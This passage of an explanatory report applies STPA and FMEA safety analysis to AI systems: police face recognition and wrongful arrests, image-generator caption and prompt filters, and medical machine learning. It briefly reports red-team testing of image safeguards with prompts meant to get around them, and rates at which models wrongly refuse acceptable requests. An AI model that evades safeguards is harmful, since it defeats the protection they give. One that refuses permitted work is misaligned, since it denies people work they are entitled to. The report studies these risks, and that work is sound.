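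The first control costs almost nothing, and there is little reason not to adopt it. A few doctors might treat a missing score as suspicious, so the screen should also show why it is missing, for instance because the database is down. The appeal route helps only patients who know that they have a score, and Amirault had never heard of hers until the nurse practitioner mentioned it. Patients would first have to be told about their scores, in a letter or a line on the prescription.

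The case review is probably the most valuable of the five, because it changes what happens to a patient after a false alarm. But a clinic that cannot discharge high-scoring patients has a reason not to accept them, and the team's original list of losses already included new patients being turned away. The rule would therefore have to cover admissions as well. It would also help if the authorities stopped holding patients' scores against their doctors, since the harmful path in the paper begins with that pressure.

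By comparison, Bamboo Health's reminder that the score should not replace a doctor's judgement is a weak control, because it is only a warning to a hurried doctor who fears an investigation.

A state could also remove these hazards by no longer showing the score, but it would lose any benefit the score has, which nobody has measured. A trial could settle whether showing the score does more good than harm by giving some clinics the score and others only the prescription history. The researchers would need to count overdoses, untreated pain and abandoned patients in both groups, including patients who had dropped out of the database.

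## Face recognition in police investigations

Police mostly use face recognition to identify an unknown person in an image, such as a robber caught on camera. By 2016, more than 3,200 state and local agencies in the United States reported using the technology in investigations, according to Jatho and colleagues, who made it the subject of their second STPA. The FBI received 152,565 search requests between December 2017 and April 2019, almost 9,000 a month.

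### From a camera image to an arrest

Forces differ in the details, but an investigation with a face search usually goes like this:

1. An investigator obtains a probe image, a picture of the unknown suspect, often a frame from a security camera.
2. The investigator or a specialist examiner submits it to the software, sometimes after brightening or sharpening it.
3. The software converts the face into a list of numbers, compares these with the numbers for every photograph in a database, and returns a candidate list with the most similar faces at the top.
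4. The examiner compares the candidates with the probe image by eye and may name one of them as a lead.
5. The investigator looks for corroboration, such as fingerprints, phone records or a witness.
6. With enough evidence for probable cause (reasonable grounds to believe that this person committed the crime), the investigator asks a court for a warrant, and officers make the arrest.

At best, a trained team runs the search and verifies the result. Jatho and colleagues note that in other places a lone investigator does this with little or no training.

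### Developers as controllers

Four machine learning researchers and an STPA expert carried out the analysis. They had no access to the version of the system that police use, and worked from patents, company descriptions, legal requirements and government testimony. The team included no police officer, defence lawyer or victim of a wrongful arrest.

The analysis has two lists of losses, one for society and one for individuals, because some harms have no single victim. Society can lose justice, public resources, opportunities for a whole group, and privacy. An individual can suffer physical harm or harassment, miss out on a job or a college place, and lose time, money, privacy, or confidence in the justice system. "Loss of justice" includes guilty people escaping conviction, so a system that never finds anyone would also count as unsafe.

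The team then linked 21 hazards to these nine losses. A selection:

| Hazard | Losses (of 9) |
|---|---|
| H2: the investigator's judgement is biased, for instance by trust in the machine | 9 |
| H9: operators make errors or lack training | 9 |
| H10: someone uses the system without authority or for an unethical purpose | 9 |
| H15: someone tampers with the photos in the database | 9 |
| H6: the investigator has too much confidence in the results | 8 |
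| H1: a court issues a wrongful warrant | 7 |
| H12: the software returns a false match | 7 |
| H11: the culprit is not in the database | 5 |
| H14: the software performs differently for different groups | 3 |

Most of the top hazards concern people, and better software would not remove them. The low count for H14 is less informative, because a group with more false matches is harmed mainly through H12 and H1.

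The face recognition algorithm is at the bottom of the control structure, and both police operations and developers direct it. All 32 unsafe control actions in the paper are actions by the developers. The team treated the developers as a controller and their decisions as control actions, in three phases: framing the problem and choosing data, building the model, and monitoring it after release.

This lets analysts record an omission as a fault. For example, one control action is to define social and ethical success measures, and the table links failure to do so to eight hazards, including wrongful warrants, overconfident investigators and unequal performance. If developers measure only how often the right person tops the list when that person is in the database, they will tune the software for that measure. The results screen will then rank faces without showing how often the top one belongs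 to an innocent stranger, and an investigator may trust the ranking too much. The resulting requirement might be that *developers must measure how often a search returns only innocent people, and must show users the result.* To meet it, developers would need the police to tell them what became of each lead.

A missing measure can lead to a wrongful warrant only indirectly, since an examiner, a detective and a judge all act in between. But ordinary testing would not reveal that the measure is missing, because no one has written a test for it.

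One entry in the tables needs correcting before anyone uses it. It says that a threshold set too low causes missed matches and one set too high causes false matches. That is true of a limit on the length of the candidate list or on the *distance* between two faces. With a similarity score the reverse is true, so a developer who followed the table would adjust the threshold in the wrong direction.

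### A lookalike, a witness and a warrant

Jatho and colleagues describe a loss scenario in which the software returns someone who only looks like the culprit, an unaware witness confirms the match, and a court issues a warrant. They write that their analysis produces such scenarios "mechanically, without the need for unstructured reflection". A similar case had already occurred in Detroit, where police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020, three years before the paper. The ACLU of Minnesota lists his case among three in the city where the warrant rested on a false match and a lineup.

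A later case closely resembles the scenario. Robert Dillon, a commercial crabber from Fort Myers, Florida, is suing the police over his August 2024 arrest for allegedly trying to lure a child at a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach. The middle column below gives the plaintiff's account, drawn from *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represents Dillon. The controls are illustrative.

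| Point in the chain | What happened to Dillon | Control that could break the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Probe image | A sheriff's office employee searched with grainy surveillance photos | An examiner rejects images below a set quality |
| Candidate list | The software returned Dillon as a possible match | A similarity threshold leaves the list empty when no face is close enough |
| Witness | A restaurant employee picked Dillon's photo from a lineup | Police hold no lineup until other evidence points to the same person |
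| Other evidence | An employee had called the suspect a "regular", but Dillon lived five hours away, and a licence plate search found no trace of his car nearby | The investigator must look for evidence against the match and record it |
| Warrant | Police left these facts out of what they told the court | The application must contain the search report and the evidence on both sides |
| Arrest | Dillon spent a night in jail and pledged the title to his truck to post bond | A prosecutor reviews the evidence within a day of the arrest |

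On this account, the police already had enough information to doubt the match, and a detective who considered it could have stopped the case without any change to the software. The STPA has a gap here because the team drew the police side of the system but did not analyse it. The published tables therefore have no row for the lineup or the warrant application, which are both police control actions.

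The lineup was also weaker evidence than it seemed. The software had searched a large database for the face most like the culprit's, while police usually choose the other photos in a lineup, the fillers, to fit a general description. An honest witness with an imperfect memory will tend to pick the face most like the culprit's, and because of the search, that face is the lookalike's. The detective then counts the same resemblance twice, once from the software and once from the witness. In *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, Yu and Wessler of the ACLU attribute at least seven wrongful arrests to lineups of this kind.

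### What 99.9% accuracy means in a search of millions

Jatho and colleagues warn that even 99.9% accuracy may not be enough for a large population. They write that a system with that accuracy, used on each of about 5.4 million adults in New York City, would misidentify 5,400 people on average. This calculation (5,400,000 × 0.001) assumes that the system checks each adult once. A detective instead compares one face with millions of photographs, so the effect of a 0.1% error rate depends on what the rate measures.

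If 0.1% of searches go wrong, the FBI's 9,000 requests a month would produce nine errors, and the paper's example overstates the problem. If instead 0.1% of comparisons between two different people produce a false match, each search of 5.4 million photographs would return about 5,400 innocent people, and the example greatly understates it.

Database size matters because every additional photograph is another chance for a lookalike. For software that compares the probe image with each photograph separately, the chance of at least one false match is

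P = 1 − (1 − f)^N

where N is the number of photographs of other people and f is the false match rate, the share of comparisons between different people that the software wrongly accepts. With a false match rate of one in a million:

| Photographs searched | Chance of at least one false match | Expected false matches |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 5,400,000 | over 99% | 5.4 |

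Some algorithms search in other ways, so the formula does not fit them and they need separate tests, according to *FRTE Demographics*, a page of official results from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face recognition software.

The false match rate depends on the threshold, the similarity score above which the software accepts a match. A higher threshold means fewer false matches but more missed culprits. Many police searches use no threshold. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) distinguishes "identification", with a threshold above zero, from "investigation", with a threshold of zero. In an investigation search, the examiner receives a list of candidates however weak the resemblance.

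Whether the culprit is in the database matters a great deal, because a search without a threshold returns a top candidate either way. In an invented example, police run 1,000 such searches, and the culprit's photograph is in the database in 600 of them. The software ranks the culprit first in 95% of those 600 searches, or 570. It ranks an innocent person first in the other 30 and in all 400 searches where the culprit has no photograph, for a total of 430. Raising the 95% to 99.9% would lower that total only to about 401. A threshold would help much more, because it could leave many of the 400 searches without a candidate, though it would also lose some of the 570 correct matches.

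### Differences between groups

A single accuracy figure can also hide large differences between groups. If software is 99.0% accurate for one group and 99.9% accurate for another, its error rate is ten times as high for the first. Jatho and colleagues point out that a vendor may still describe such software as over 99% accurate for everyone and treat that as equality.

NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) found differences in accuracy by race, age and sex in most algorithms. *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (Price, 2019) reports that false matches were more common for African American women in searches of an FBI database of 1.6 million mugshots. Not every algorithm had this fault, and the most equitable ones were also among the most accurate, so a police force can avoid much of the problem through its choice of software.

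NIST's later tests of one-to-one comparisons, with results updated in March 2025, cover people from five regions of birth, five age groups and both sexes. Poor photographs mainly cause missed matches, for instance when the lighting is too dim for dark skin. False matches occur even with excellent photographs, and one possible cause is that developers trained the algorithm on too few faces from a group.

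NIST also warns that large searches can magnify these gaps. Suppose the false match rate is one in a million for one group and ten in a million for another, and the database holds 100,000 photographs of each. By the formula above, a search for a culprit from the first group has about a 10% chance of a false match within that group, compared with 63% for the second. A group that police arrest more often will also have more mugshots in the database, which raises its risk further. Yu and Wessler report that most of the people in the known wrongful arrests have been Black, though unequal error rates in the software are only one possible reason.

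### The Detroit settlement

The most detailed police rules came out of a lawsuit by Robert Williams, whom Detroit police had accused of shoplifting after a false match. According to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, the suit alleged that the detective misled the magistrate by leaving facts out of the warrant application, and that the city had no policy on face recognition at the time. Detroit did not admit liability but agreed to change its rules and to pay $300,000 (White, 2024, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*).

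The terms are in an agreement attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024):

- Searches: officers may search only with still images, and only in cases of homicide, sexual assault, robbery, aggravated assault or first-degree home invasion. They may not use the technology for surveillance of the public or to assess immigration status.
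- Leads: the examiner must reject an unsuitable image, and a second examiner and a supervisor must sign off on any lead.
- Lineups: a supervisor must first confirm that independent, reliable evidence points to the suspect, and a face match does not count. The lineup may not include the photo that the search produced. The officer who runs it must not know who the suspect is.
- Arrests: a face match is not enough for an arrest or a warrant request, even together with a lineup identification. Two commanding officers must approve in writing.
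- Disclosure: the search report must go with any warrant request. It gives the original image, any edits and anything that makes the result less reliable.
- Enforcement: a violation is major misconduct, with dismissal as the remedy. The court can enforce the agreement until June 2028, and the police may not propose weaker rules before then.

The report must also state how many other photographs of the same person the database contains. If the database holds eight photographs of a man and only one resembles the culprit, the match is probably false.

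These rules apply at most points in Dillon's chain. They specify what must support an arrest but include little about searching for evidence that clears a suspect, such as an alibi. They also set no similarity threshold.

The limit on crimes is the strongest control because it removes the hazard for a whole class of cases. Shoplifting is not on the list, so the new rules would have barred the search that led to Williams. Most of the other terms are procedures, which rank low among safety controls because people can fail to follow them, as two cases elsewhere illustrate. In Florence, Kentucky, department policy already treated face matches only as leads when a detective had the wrong man arrested, according to a lawsuit. In Reno, Nevada, an officer testified in January 2026 that a match required corroboration and that there had been none when he arrested Jason Killinger, according to the complaint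 quoted in Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*. Detroit's rules have the advantage of requiring several signatures and being enforceable by a federal judge, although field studies of human review give reason to doubt that extra reviewers catch every error.

In their STPA, Jatho and colleagues assign all the unsafe control actions to developers, whereas the Detroit settlement binds the police and places no requirements on the software company. Neither provides for police to count leads that pointed to an innocent person. Under the settlement, Detroit police must report each week how many searches they ran, for which crimes, and how many produced leads. Each year they must also report any lawsuits and the number of cases in which the technology helped. The required figures therefore don't separate false leads from other leads, though a lawsuit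 over one would be reported.

The agreement required the department, within 180 days, to audit every arrest and warrant that followed a face match between February 2017 and August 2023 and to tell the prosecutor about any that lacked independent evidence.

There is weak evidence that wrongful arrests in Detroit have fallen since the settlement. Detroit accounts for three of the first eight arrests on Yu and Wessler's list, but none of the five made after the settlement. With only three known Detroit cases before the settlement, two years without another could easily be luck. Cases can also take years to surface. For example, Maryland police obtained warrants against Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma, over bank fraud in a state she had never visited. She was arrested in June 2021 and spent six months in jail, but the ACLU did not write to the police about her case until 2026.

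### The police case

Supporters of face searches argue that they give detectives a lead when the police have a picture but no name. Detroit's own report form carries a warning in capitals that the result is not a positive identification. Supporters therefore blame the investigation that followed the search in Williams's case, and they think better rules can fix the problem. The Detroit police made a similar argument in a statement to Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024). They said that officers had only general policies to guide them when they arrested Williams, and that the department had since created a specific policy with three independent sign-offs.

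In response to the charge of bias, the Security Industry Association argues in *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* that critics look at the wrong software, because NIST tests any algorithm a developer submits and the weaker ones are less likely to reach commercial products. In August 2026 the vendor IDEMIA reported first place in all of NIST's mugshot searches, including one with 12 million identities, according to ID Tech's *IDEMIA reports top placements in latest NIST face recognition tests* (2026). The association and IDEMIA both have a commercial interest, but the point about weak algorithms is fair. Better algorithms help someone like Dillon less than these scores suggest, because a police mugshot is a far better photograph than a grainy surveillance image, and no algorithm can find a culprit who isn't in the database.

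Supporters could also point out that wrongful arrests are few compared with the number of searches. The ACLU knew of 15 nationwide by June 2026, while the FBI handled about 9,000 requests in one month. This comparison makes the technology look safer than it is, since most searches never lead to an arrest. The 15 are also only the cases that came to light, and *Incident 815* in the AI Incident Database concerns police who used face recognition without defendants' knowledge. On the other hand, detectives who cannot search for a face must rely more on tips and witnesses' memories, which also lead to innocent people being jailed. To settle the argument, police would have to record how many leads were right and how many were wrong.

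### The law in late 2026

American courts are still deciding how much weight to give a face match. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a suit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police arrested in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), the judge held that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The detective denies wrongdoing, and the case has not gone to trial. The ACLU's June count includes no cases from Kentucky, so Osorio's appears to be at least the sixteenth known case.

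Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman who spent six months in jail, has a similar claim pending. She alleges that North Dakota police had no corroborating evidence (McConvey, 2026, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*).

The Kentucky ruling does not settle what counts as corroboration. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking in February 2023, when she was eight months pregnant, and held her for ten hours, according to Michigan Public's *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police* (2025). Face recognition software had matched her photo to gas station video, and the victim then picked her from a lineup. In August 2025 a federal judge ruled for the officer she had sued, finding that Woodruff had not shown that police lacked probable cause. Her lawyer told Insurance Journal (2025) that Woodruff would appeal.

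Detroit's new policy forbids an arrest on that combination, so the settlement is stricter than the constitution as the judge applied it. Yu and Wessler report that Indiana has put a similar protection into state law and that more than 20 cities and other jurisdictions ban police from using the technology. A committee in New Jersey has advanced a bill to limit face matches in arrest warrants. In September 2026, members of Congress revived a proposal that would require explicit authorisation for federal biometric systems (Kimery, 2026, *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*). Where no such rule applies, a false match and a mistaken witness may still be enough for a lawful arrest.

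## Image generators used by professional artists

A text-to-image model turns a written description, or prompt, into a picture. Digital artists were among the first to use these models once companies opened them to the public. A filmmaker who used to sketch storyboards by hand could type a description of each scene and show a client the results the same day. The same model might also reproduce someone's private photograph, generate images with racial stereotypes, or depict well only the things that one culture has words for.

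In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) applied both FMEA and STPA to an image generator used by professional artists. They could question developers and users, whereas the opioid and face recognition teams had used only STPA and worked from documents. The case later became part of the basis for a guideline on running STPA on AI systems. It describes a 2023 product, and image generators have changed a good deal since then.

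### Six analyses of one product

The researchers, who worked at McGill University and Google Research, held three 90-minute workshops with 15 professional artists from six countries. They also interviewed eight people from industry who had built or evaluated text-to-image models or managed their release. They then picked three stages in the life of the product:

- Developers filter a large collection of captioned images to make a training set.
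- Developers combine the trained model with one filter that checks prompts and another that checks finished images.
- A filmmaker uses the product to make a storyboard for a client.

The lead researcher ran each method once on each stage, and three colleagues commented on the drafts. Each analysis took 10 to 12 hours. The team deliberately used both methods unmodified to test whether they would reveal social harm.

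| Stage | Failure modes (FMEA) | Unsafe control actions (STPA) |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the model with filters | 14 | 16 |
| Use by a filmmaker | 11 | 9 |
| Total | 47 | 47 |

Twelve of the 22 failure modes in data preparation had clear social or ethical consequences. The other ten concerned performance, such as a training set too small to produce sharp pictures.

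The equal totals are a coincidence and are weak evidence of which method is better. They depend on how much of each stage the team chose to cover. In the third stage, for instance, the FMEA covered three of the filmmaker's seven steps. The same person also ran both methods on the same information, so a finding from one could easily have carried over into the other. Readers can check only part of the STPA count, because the appendix prints the same eight unsafe control actions for the first two stages and gives a complete list only for the third.

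Comparisons on ordinary safety problems are also inconclusive. Sulaman and colleagues applied STPA and FMEA to a collision avoidance system for cars and got similar results. In *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016), people using STPA were on average 12% more effective than those using FMEA, but took 22 minutes longer.

A bigger problem with the image case is that its list of losses is incomplete. The team derived six from what artists and developers said they valued: loss of creativity, diversity, accessibility, efficiency, quality and reputation. The list omits income and artists' control over their own work, yet the paper mentions artists' worries about companies training models on their art and about losing their living to those models. The first stage also begins after the developers have obtained the images, so the analysis does not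 cover whether they should have used them. It therefore leaves out what is probably artists' best-known complaint about these products.

### A filter that removes new English words

A text-to-image model learns to associate words with visual features by training on millions of captioned images. For the data stage, the team followed the public documentation of Parti, a Google model. Its developers used six filters, one of which removed non-English captions.

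A photograph of a jacket might carry the caption "peng garms", London slang for good-looking clothes. A language filter trained mostly on formal English could easily classify the caption as foreign and remove both it and the photograph from the training data. If the filter does this every time, the image generator never learns the phrase, and a filmmaker from south London who uses it in a prompt gets a picture of something else.

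Rismani and colleagues found this failure with FMEA and had not seen it discussed for image generators before. They note that new words often come from marginalised groups, so the loss would fall mainly on artists from those groups. An FMEA row for it could look like this, with the cause and the control added here as illustrations:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Function | Remove captions that are not in English |
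| Failure mode | The filter also removes English captions with new words or words used by particular social groups |
| Effect | The model cannot draw what the words describe, and artists from those groups stop using it |
| Cause | The filter learned English from older or more formal text |
| Control | Someone reads a sample of the discarded captions |

STPA identified the same problem by starting from a hazard in the data stage, a training set that lacks diverse representation. This hazard can lead to losses of diversity, accessibility, efficiency and reputation. One control action that affects it is the design of the filter for non-English text, which is done by the product team that develops the model. The action is unsafe when the filter also discards English captions from some groups.

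A loss scenario then has to explain why a competent team would do this. In a likely scenario, the team sees how many captions the filter removed but never sees which ones. Its process model is that the removed captions were foreign, and it gets no feedback that contradicts this.

The paper includes only one STPA row about this filter, and that row omits the social harm. It describes the filter removing so much data that the training set becomes small, and links this only to the hazard of low-quality data. Whether the loss is also unfair depends on whose captions the filter removes. An analyst who writes "removes a large portion of the captions written by young Londoners" in the context column, rather than "removes a large portion of data", will see the possible unfairness.

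The study did not test a real filter to count how many such captions it dropped, so the frequency of this failure is unknown. The failure is plausible, and developers could check for it in an afternoon.

### Problems between teams

STPA also identified problems that the FMEA had missed, most of which concerned people. The two human controllers in the control structure for the data stage are a responsible ML team, which sets requirements for what the data may contain, and the product team, which builds the filters. One unsafe control action occurs when the responsible ML team delivers its filtering requirements too late, because the product team may have no time to add a filter or may already have trained the model. The analysts linked this delay to all three hazards of the stage: low-quality data, harmful content and a lack of diversity.

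In the combined product, the responsible ML team designs the filter that checks finished images, and the product team adjusts the model. In the analysts' control structure, the product team gets no information about blocked images. If the model keeps producing indecent pictures from innocent prompts, the filter may catch most of them, and the product team will not know to fix the model.

FMEA might also have found the delay with different input. The analysts took its list of steps from Parti's six filters, so the list left out agreeing on the requirements. The FMEA came close, listing a missing requirement as the cause of one privacy failure, but it has no column for who should have supplied the requirement or when. STPA makes analysts include that person in a diagram before they look for what could go wrong, which is an advantage in companies where one team seldom sees another's work.

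Rismani and colleagues suggest using both FMEA and STPA. People who know one process well, such as the engineers who filter the data, can run an FMEA on it. Someone with a view of the whole product should run the STPA, preferably first, because changing how teams and models fit together is harder than changing a single step.

### Three controls for the image product

The findings translate into changes to the product and the process behind it. These controls are illustrations:

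| Finding | Safety requirement | Design-level control |
|---|---|---|
| The language filter removes new English words | The filter must not discard English captions because of who uses the words | Each filter run sets aside 1,000 random discards. Speakers of several dialects read them, and the developers retrain the filter on its mistakes |
| Filtering requirements arrive too late | No training may start before the product team has the requirements and has built the filters | The training software refuses to start until it finds an approved list of requirements and a passed test for each |
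| Nobody tells the product team what the image filter blocks | The product team must know which kinds of prompt lead to blocked images | A weekly report counts blocked images by topic, and a sharp rise opens a task for the product team |

The second control is the strongest of the three because it works even when everyone is in a hurry. Its weak point is that a team with a launch date could approve a list of only two items, so someone outside the product team should have to sign the list.

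A more thorough solution is to drop the language filter and train on every language. This would remove the hazard and help with a failure mode from the third stage, in which artists cannot write prompts in their native language. But it would make the second stage harder, because the safety filters would also have to understand the added languages. The team had already noted that a prompt filter may fail on Arabic written in Latin letters.

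### The trouble with the risk priority number

With 47 failure modes, developers need to know where to start, and FMEA answers with the risk priority number (RPN), the product of severity, occurrence and difficulty of detection. Rismani and colleagues published scores for a few rows. These three concern the filter for sensitive data:

| Failure mode | S | O | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The filter catches only some sensitive data | 9 | 7 | 5 | 315 |
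| The filter also removes harmless data | 8 | 7 | 2 | 112 |
| Nobody filters the sensitive data at all | 10 | 4 | 2 | 80 |

By these numbers, developers should worry more about a training set that is too small than about one that contains many people's private data.

Ties between very different failures are a problem here too. A model that sometimes reproduces a real patient's medical photograph might score 9 × 4 × 7 = 252, the same as a prompt filter that often makes an artist reword a harmless request (4 × 9 × 7).

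The underlying fault is that the scores are ordinal. A severity of 10 is worse than 8, but the scale doesn't establish by how much. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) objects that multiplication is not defined on such scales. If the standard had labelled its top grade of severity 15 instead of 10, the grades would still be in the same order, but the missing filter in the table above would score 15 × 4 × 2 = 120 and overtake the small training set at 112. The ranking of these two failures therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of label.

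The products are also unevenly spread. Only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur, according to *Risk analysis for long term disposal of radioactive nuclear waste* (2018), and none is between 901 and 999. Raising one scale by one grade can add one point at the bottom of the range and 100 at the top.

Detection is also difficult to score because the same scale covers controls that act at different times. In the row with no filter, the control is a check before training starts, which prevents the harm. In the row with the leaky filter, the control is to monitor the finished model's output, and a user may have seen a private photograph by the time someone notices it there.

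Engineers who still use the number mostly accept these criticisms and claim less for it. Emert, Vallhagen Dahlgren and colleagues (2026), in *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance*, used it to compare three ways of checking treatment plans in proton therapy, a form of radiotherapy. They scored 44 failure modes with no check in place, then again under each method. The total fell by 40.3% with checks of the machine's log files, by 34.7% with physical measurements and by 8.5% with a second dose calculation.

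They think the 40% figure can serve as a rough comparative score if the same people apply the same scale to the same process before and after a change, and look at the overall pattern rather than small differences between single rows. They do not take it to mean that log files prevent 40% of injuries. They also admit that scores vary a lot between assessors, by a factor of ten in one study.

In Accendo Reliability's *Prioritizing risk for corrective actions in an FMEA*, the engineer Carl Carlson, whose FMEA handbook Rismani and colleagues followed, offers a simpler fix: teams should first address everything of severity 9 or 10, regardless of RPN, and use the RPN only to rank the rest. He advises against a fixed RPN threshold for action because people under pressure will lower their scores to stay below it. He has since added a note that points readers to better methods than the RPN. One alternative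 is an action priority table, which assigns high, medium or low priority to each combination of scores without multiplying them.

Carlson's rule fixes the examples above by ranking the medical photograph before the reworded prompt, and the missing privacy filter before the small training set. But it puts all the weight on severity, which is the score people are most likely to dispute for social harm. In the published rows for the prompt filter, letting inappropriate words through has a severity of 6 and rejecting harmless prompts has a severity of 7. An artist might agree with that order, but the parent of a teenager who uses the same product probably would not.

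### Where to set a filter

The disagreement becomes concrete when developers set a filter's threshold. A typical filter gives each prompt a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be harmful, and blocks prompts above some limit. A lower limit stops more harmful prompts and also more harmless ones. In an invented example, users send 10,000 prompts, of which 100 are harmful:

| Block above | Harmful prompts let through | Harmless prompts blocked | Total cost |
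|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 30 | 50 | 30r + 50 |
| 0.7 | 15 | 200 | 15r + 200 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 800 | 5r + 800 |

Here r is the number of blocked harmless prompts that would be as bad as letting one harmful prompt through. Moving from 0.9 to 0.7 stops 15 more harmful prompts and blocks 150 more harmless ones, so it is worthwhile if r is above 10. Moving from 0.7 to 0.5 stops only 10 more harmful prompts and blocks 600 more harmless ones, so it is worthwhile only if r is above 60.

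The value of r is a judgement about harm, so testing cannot determine it. For sexual images of children, r should be enormous and the limit very low. For blood in a battle scene, r may be about five. A single limit for all topics would either let through the worst material or make the product useless to anyone filming a war. Developers who set limits by topic still have to choose each one, and they should record the r they used so that others can object to it.

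The total also doesn't show whose prompts are blocked. Rismani and colleagues found that a filter may reflect the norms of one group and work badly for another, and that it may reject innocent word combinations because they often appear near harmful material. If most of the 200 blocked prompts come from artists of one culture, the average won't show it. A better filter would reduce both kinds of error, so retraining it on its mistakes is often a better use of time than moving the limit.

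OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) reports a similar trade-off in a real product. OpenAI tested GPT-4o's image generation with thousands of prompts based on testers' attempts to get around its safeguards. With filters on prompts and images, 4.5% of results were unsafe, and the system wrongly refused 5.9% of acceptable requests. When the chat model could also refuse requests, unsafe results fell to 2.9%, but wrongful refusals rose to 14.4%.

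### Filters and provenance marks since 2025

OpenAI's image products still run one check before the model and another after it, as the 2023 analysis assumed, but the checks have become much more capable. According to the *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), a classifier first screens the request. A separate model, trained to reason about the content rules, then examines any text and pictures that go into the generator, as well as the finished image before the user sees it.

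OpenAI tested this system with prompts designed to produce forbidden images, and 685 of the 3,112 resulting images broke its rules. The check on requests would have caught 77.2% of these, and the check on images 87.3%. Together they would have caught 96.1% and missed 27 images. If the two checks erred independently, both would miss about 2.9% of the images (12.7% × 22.8%), or 20. The actual figure is a little higher because the checks tend to miss the same images, so adding more filters of the same kind would probably help less than multiplying their error rates suggests.

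The product also has a mode that reasons before it draws, which OpenAI trained to turn harmful requests into safe pictures. In this mode, 6.7% of images broke the rules, compared with 22.0% in the ordinary mode. The filters caught 87.5% of the rule-breaking images from the reasoning mode, a smaller share than in the ordinary mode. Undetected forbidden images appeared in about the same share of attempts, 0.8% in the reasoning mode and 0.9% in the ordinary one, although the filters' catch rate alone would suggest that the reasoning mode was more dangerous.

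Later in 2026, OpenAI replaced the first classifier with language model checks and began analysing prompts and uploaded pictures together to spot malicious edits. On a set of hostile prompts, the main new model showed the user an unsafe image 1.09% of the time, compared with 1.64% for its predecessor, but the difference was not statistically significant (OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*).

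Neither of the 2026 cards reports how often harmless requests were blocked, the failure with the higher severity score in the 2023 analysis. Even a low rate would affect many people. By November 2026, users were making 4 billion images a week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). If the filters wrongly blocked one harmless image in a thousand, about four million would be blocked each week.

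Some harm happens after an image has passed every filter. One hazard in the filmmaker's stage was a finished video that spreads false and harmful information. Developers now try to limit this with provenance marks, which indicate that a picture came from an AI model. OpenAI attaches a record to the image file under an industry standard called C2PA. The record can contain details of the image's origin, but a screenshot doesn't include it. OpenAI also puts an invisible watermark in the picture itself, for which it now uses Google DeepMind's SynthID.

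A provenance mark is about as weak a safety control as a warning label, because a viewer or platform has to check for it and act on the result. A missing mark is also little evidence that a person made the picture, since it may come from a generator that doesn't add one.

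## A sepsis alarm for newborns and an insulin-dosing algorithm

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani and colleagues studied the storyboarding case alongside two medical systems still in development, an alarm for sepsis in premature babies and an algorithm that doses insulin, to find out whether STPA needs changes for different kinds of machine learning. The two medical systems also differ in human oversight, since a doctor decides what to do about a sepsis alarm but nobody approves the insulin doses.

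### What the developers were building

Late-onset sepsis is a dangerous infection that a newborn picks up from its surroundings after the first week of life. Its early signs resemble those of other conditions, and laboratory tests often confirm it late. Doctors therefore tend to give antibiotics as soon as they suspect it, although the drugs have side effects.

*Development and clinical impact assessment of a machine-learning model for early prediction* (van den Berg and colleagues, 2023) describes an alarm that a Dutch team built from heart rate and oxygen readings that hospitals routinely collect. The team used the records of 292 premature infants with late-onset sepsis and 1,497 without. The model is a logistic regression, like the opioid score, though Rismani and colleagues call it a linear regression. At the moment when doctors first suspected an infection, the model scored an infant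 with sepsis higher than one without about 73% of the time. The team then replayed whole hospital stays hour by hour. With no more than three alarms a day, the model detected at least 47% of cases before doctors suspected an infection. Because this was a simulation on old records, it does not show that any baby would have received treatment sooner. At the time of the STPA, the hospital was running the alarm in the background, and doctors did not use it.

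The insulin project is further from use with patients. Some people with diabetes wear an artificial pancreas, which consists of a glucose sensor, a pump and a program that sets the dose. Researchers in Canada want to write that program with reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm tries actions and learns which ones earn higher numerical rewards. They hope to fit the dose to the individual. Standard doses come from clinical trials, for which people with several illnesses or from minority groups are often ineligible. *On the Challenges of using Reinforcement Learning in Precision Drug Dosing* (Basu, Legault and colleagues, 2023) describes work with simulated patients.

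The STPA's lead author spoke to two people who had helped build the sepsis alarm and otherwise relied mainly on the published study. For the insulin algorithm, she worked with two reinforcement learning researchers, one of whom developed dosing algorithms and knew the clinical setting well. They met monthly for eight months according to the main text, but "bi-weekly" from February to August 2023 according to the supplement. The sources for the two cases include no nurse, parent or person with diabetes.

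### Losses and system boundaries

The analysts sorted the losses into three kinds:

| Kind of loss | Sepsis alarm | Insulin algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Bodily harm | Death or injury of an infant | Death or injury of the patient |
| Poor performance | Lost time; damage to the doctor's reputation | Lost efficiency; lost money |
| Social harm | Loss of the patient's privacy | Loss of quality of life, including comfort and autonomy |

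The doctor's reputation could also go in the last row, because losing colleagues' trust over a machine's false alarms is a social harm. The supplement adds quality of care and technology to the sepsis list as a fifth loss.

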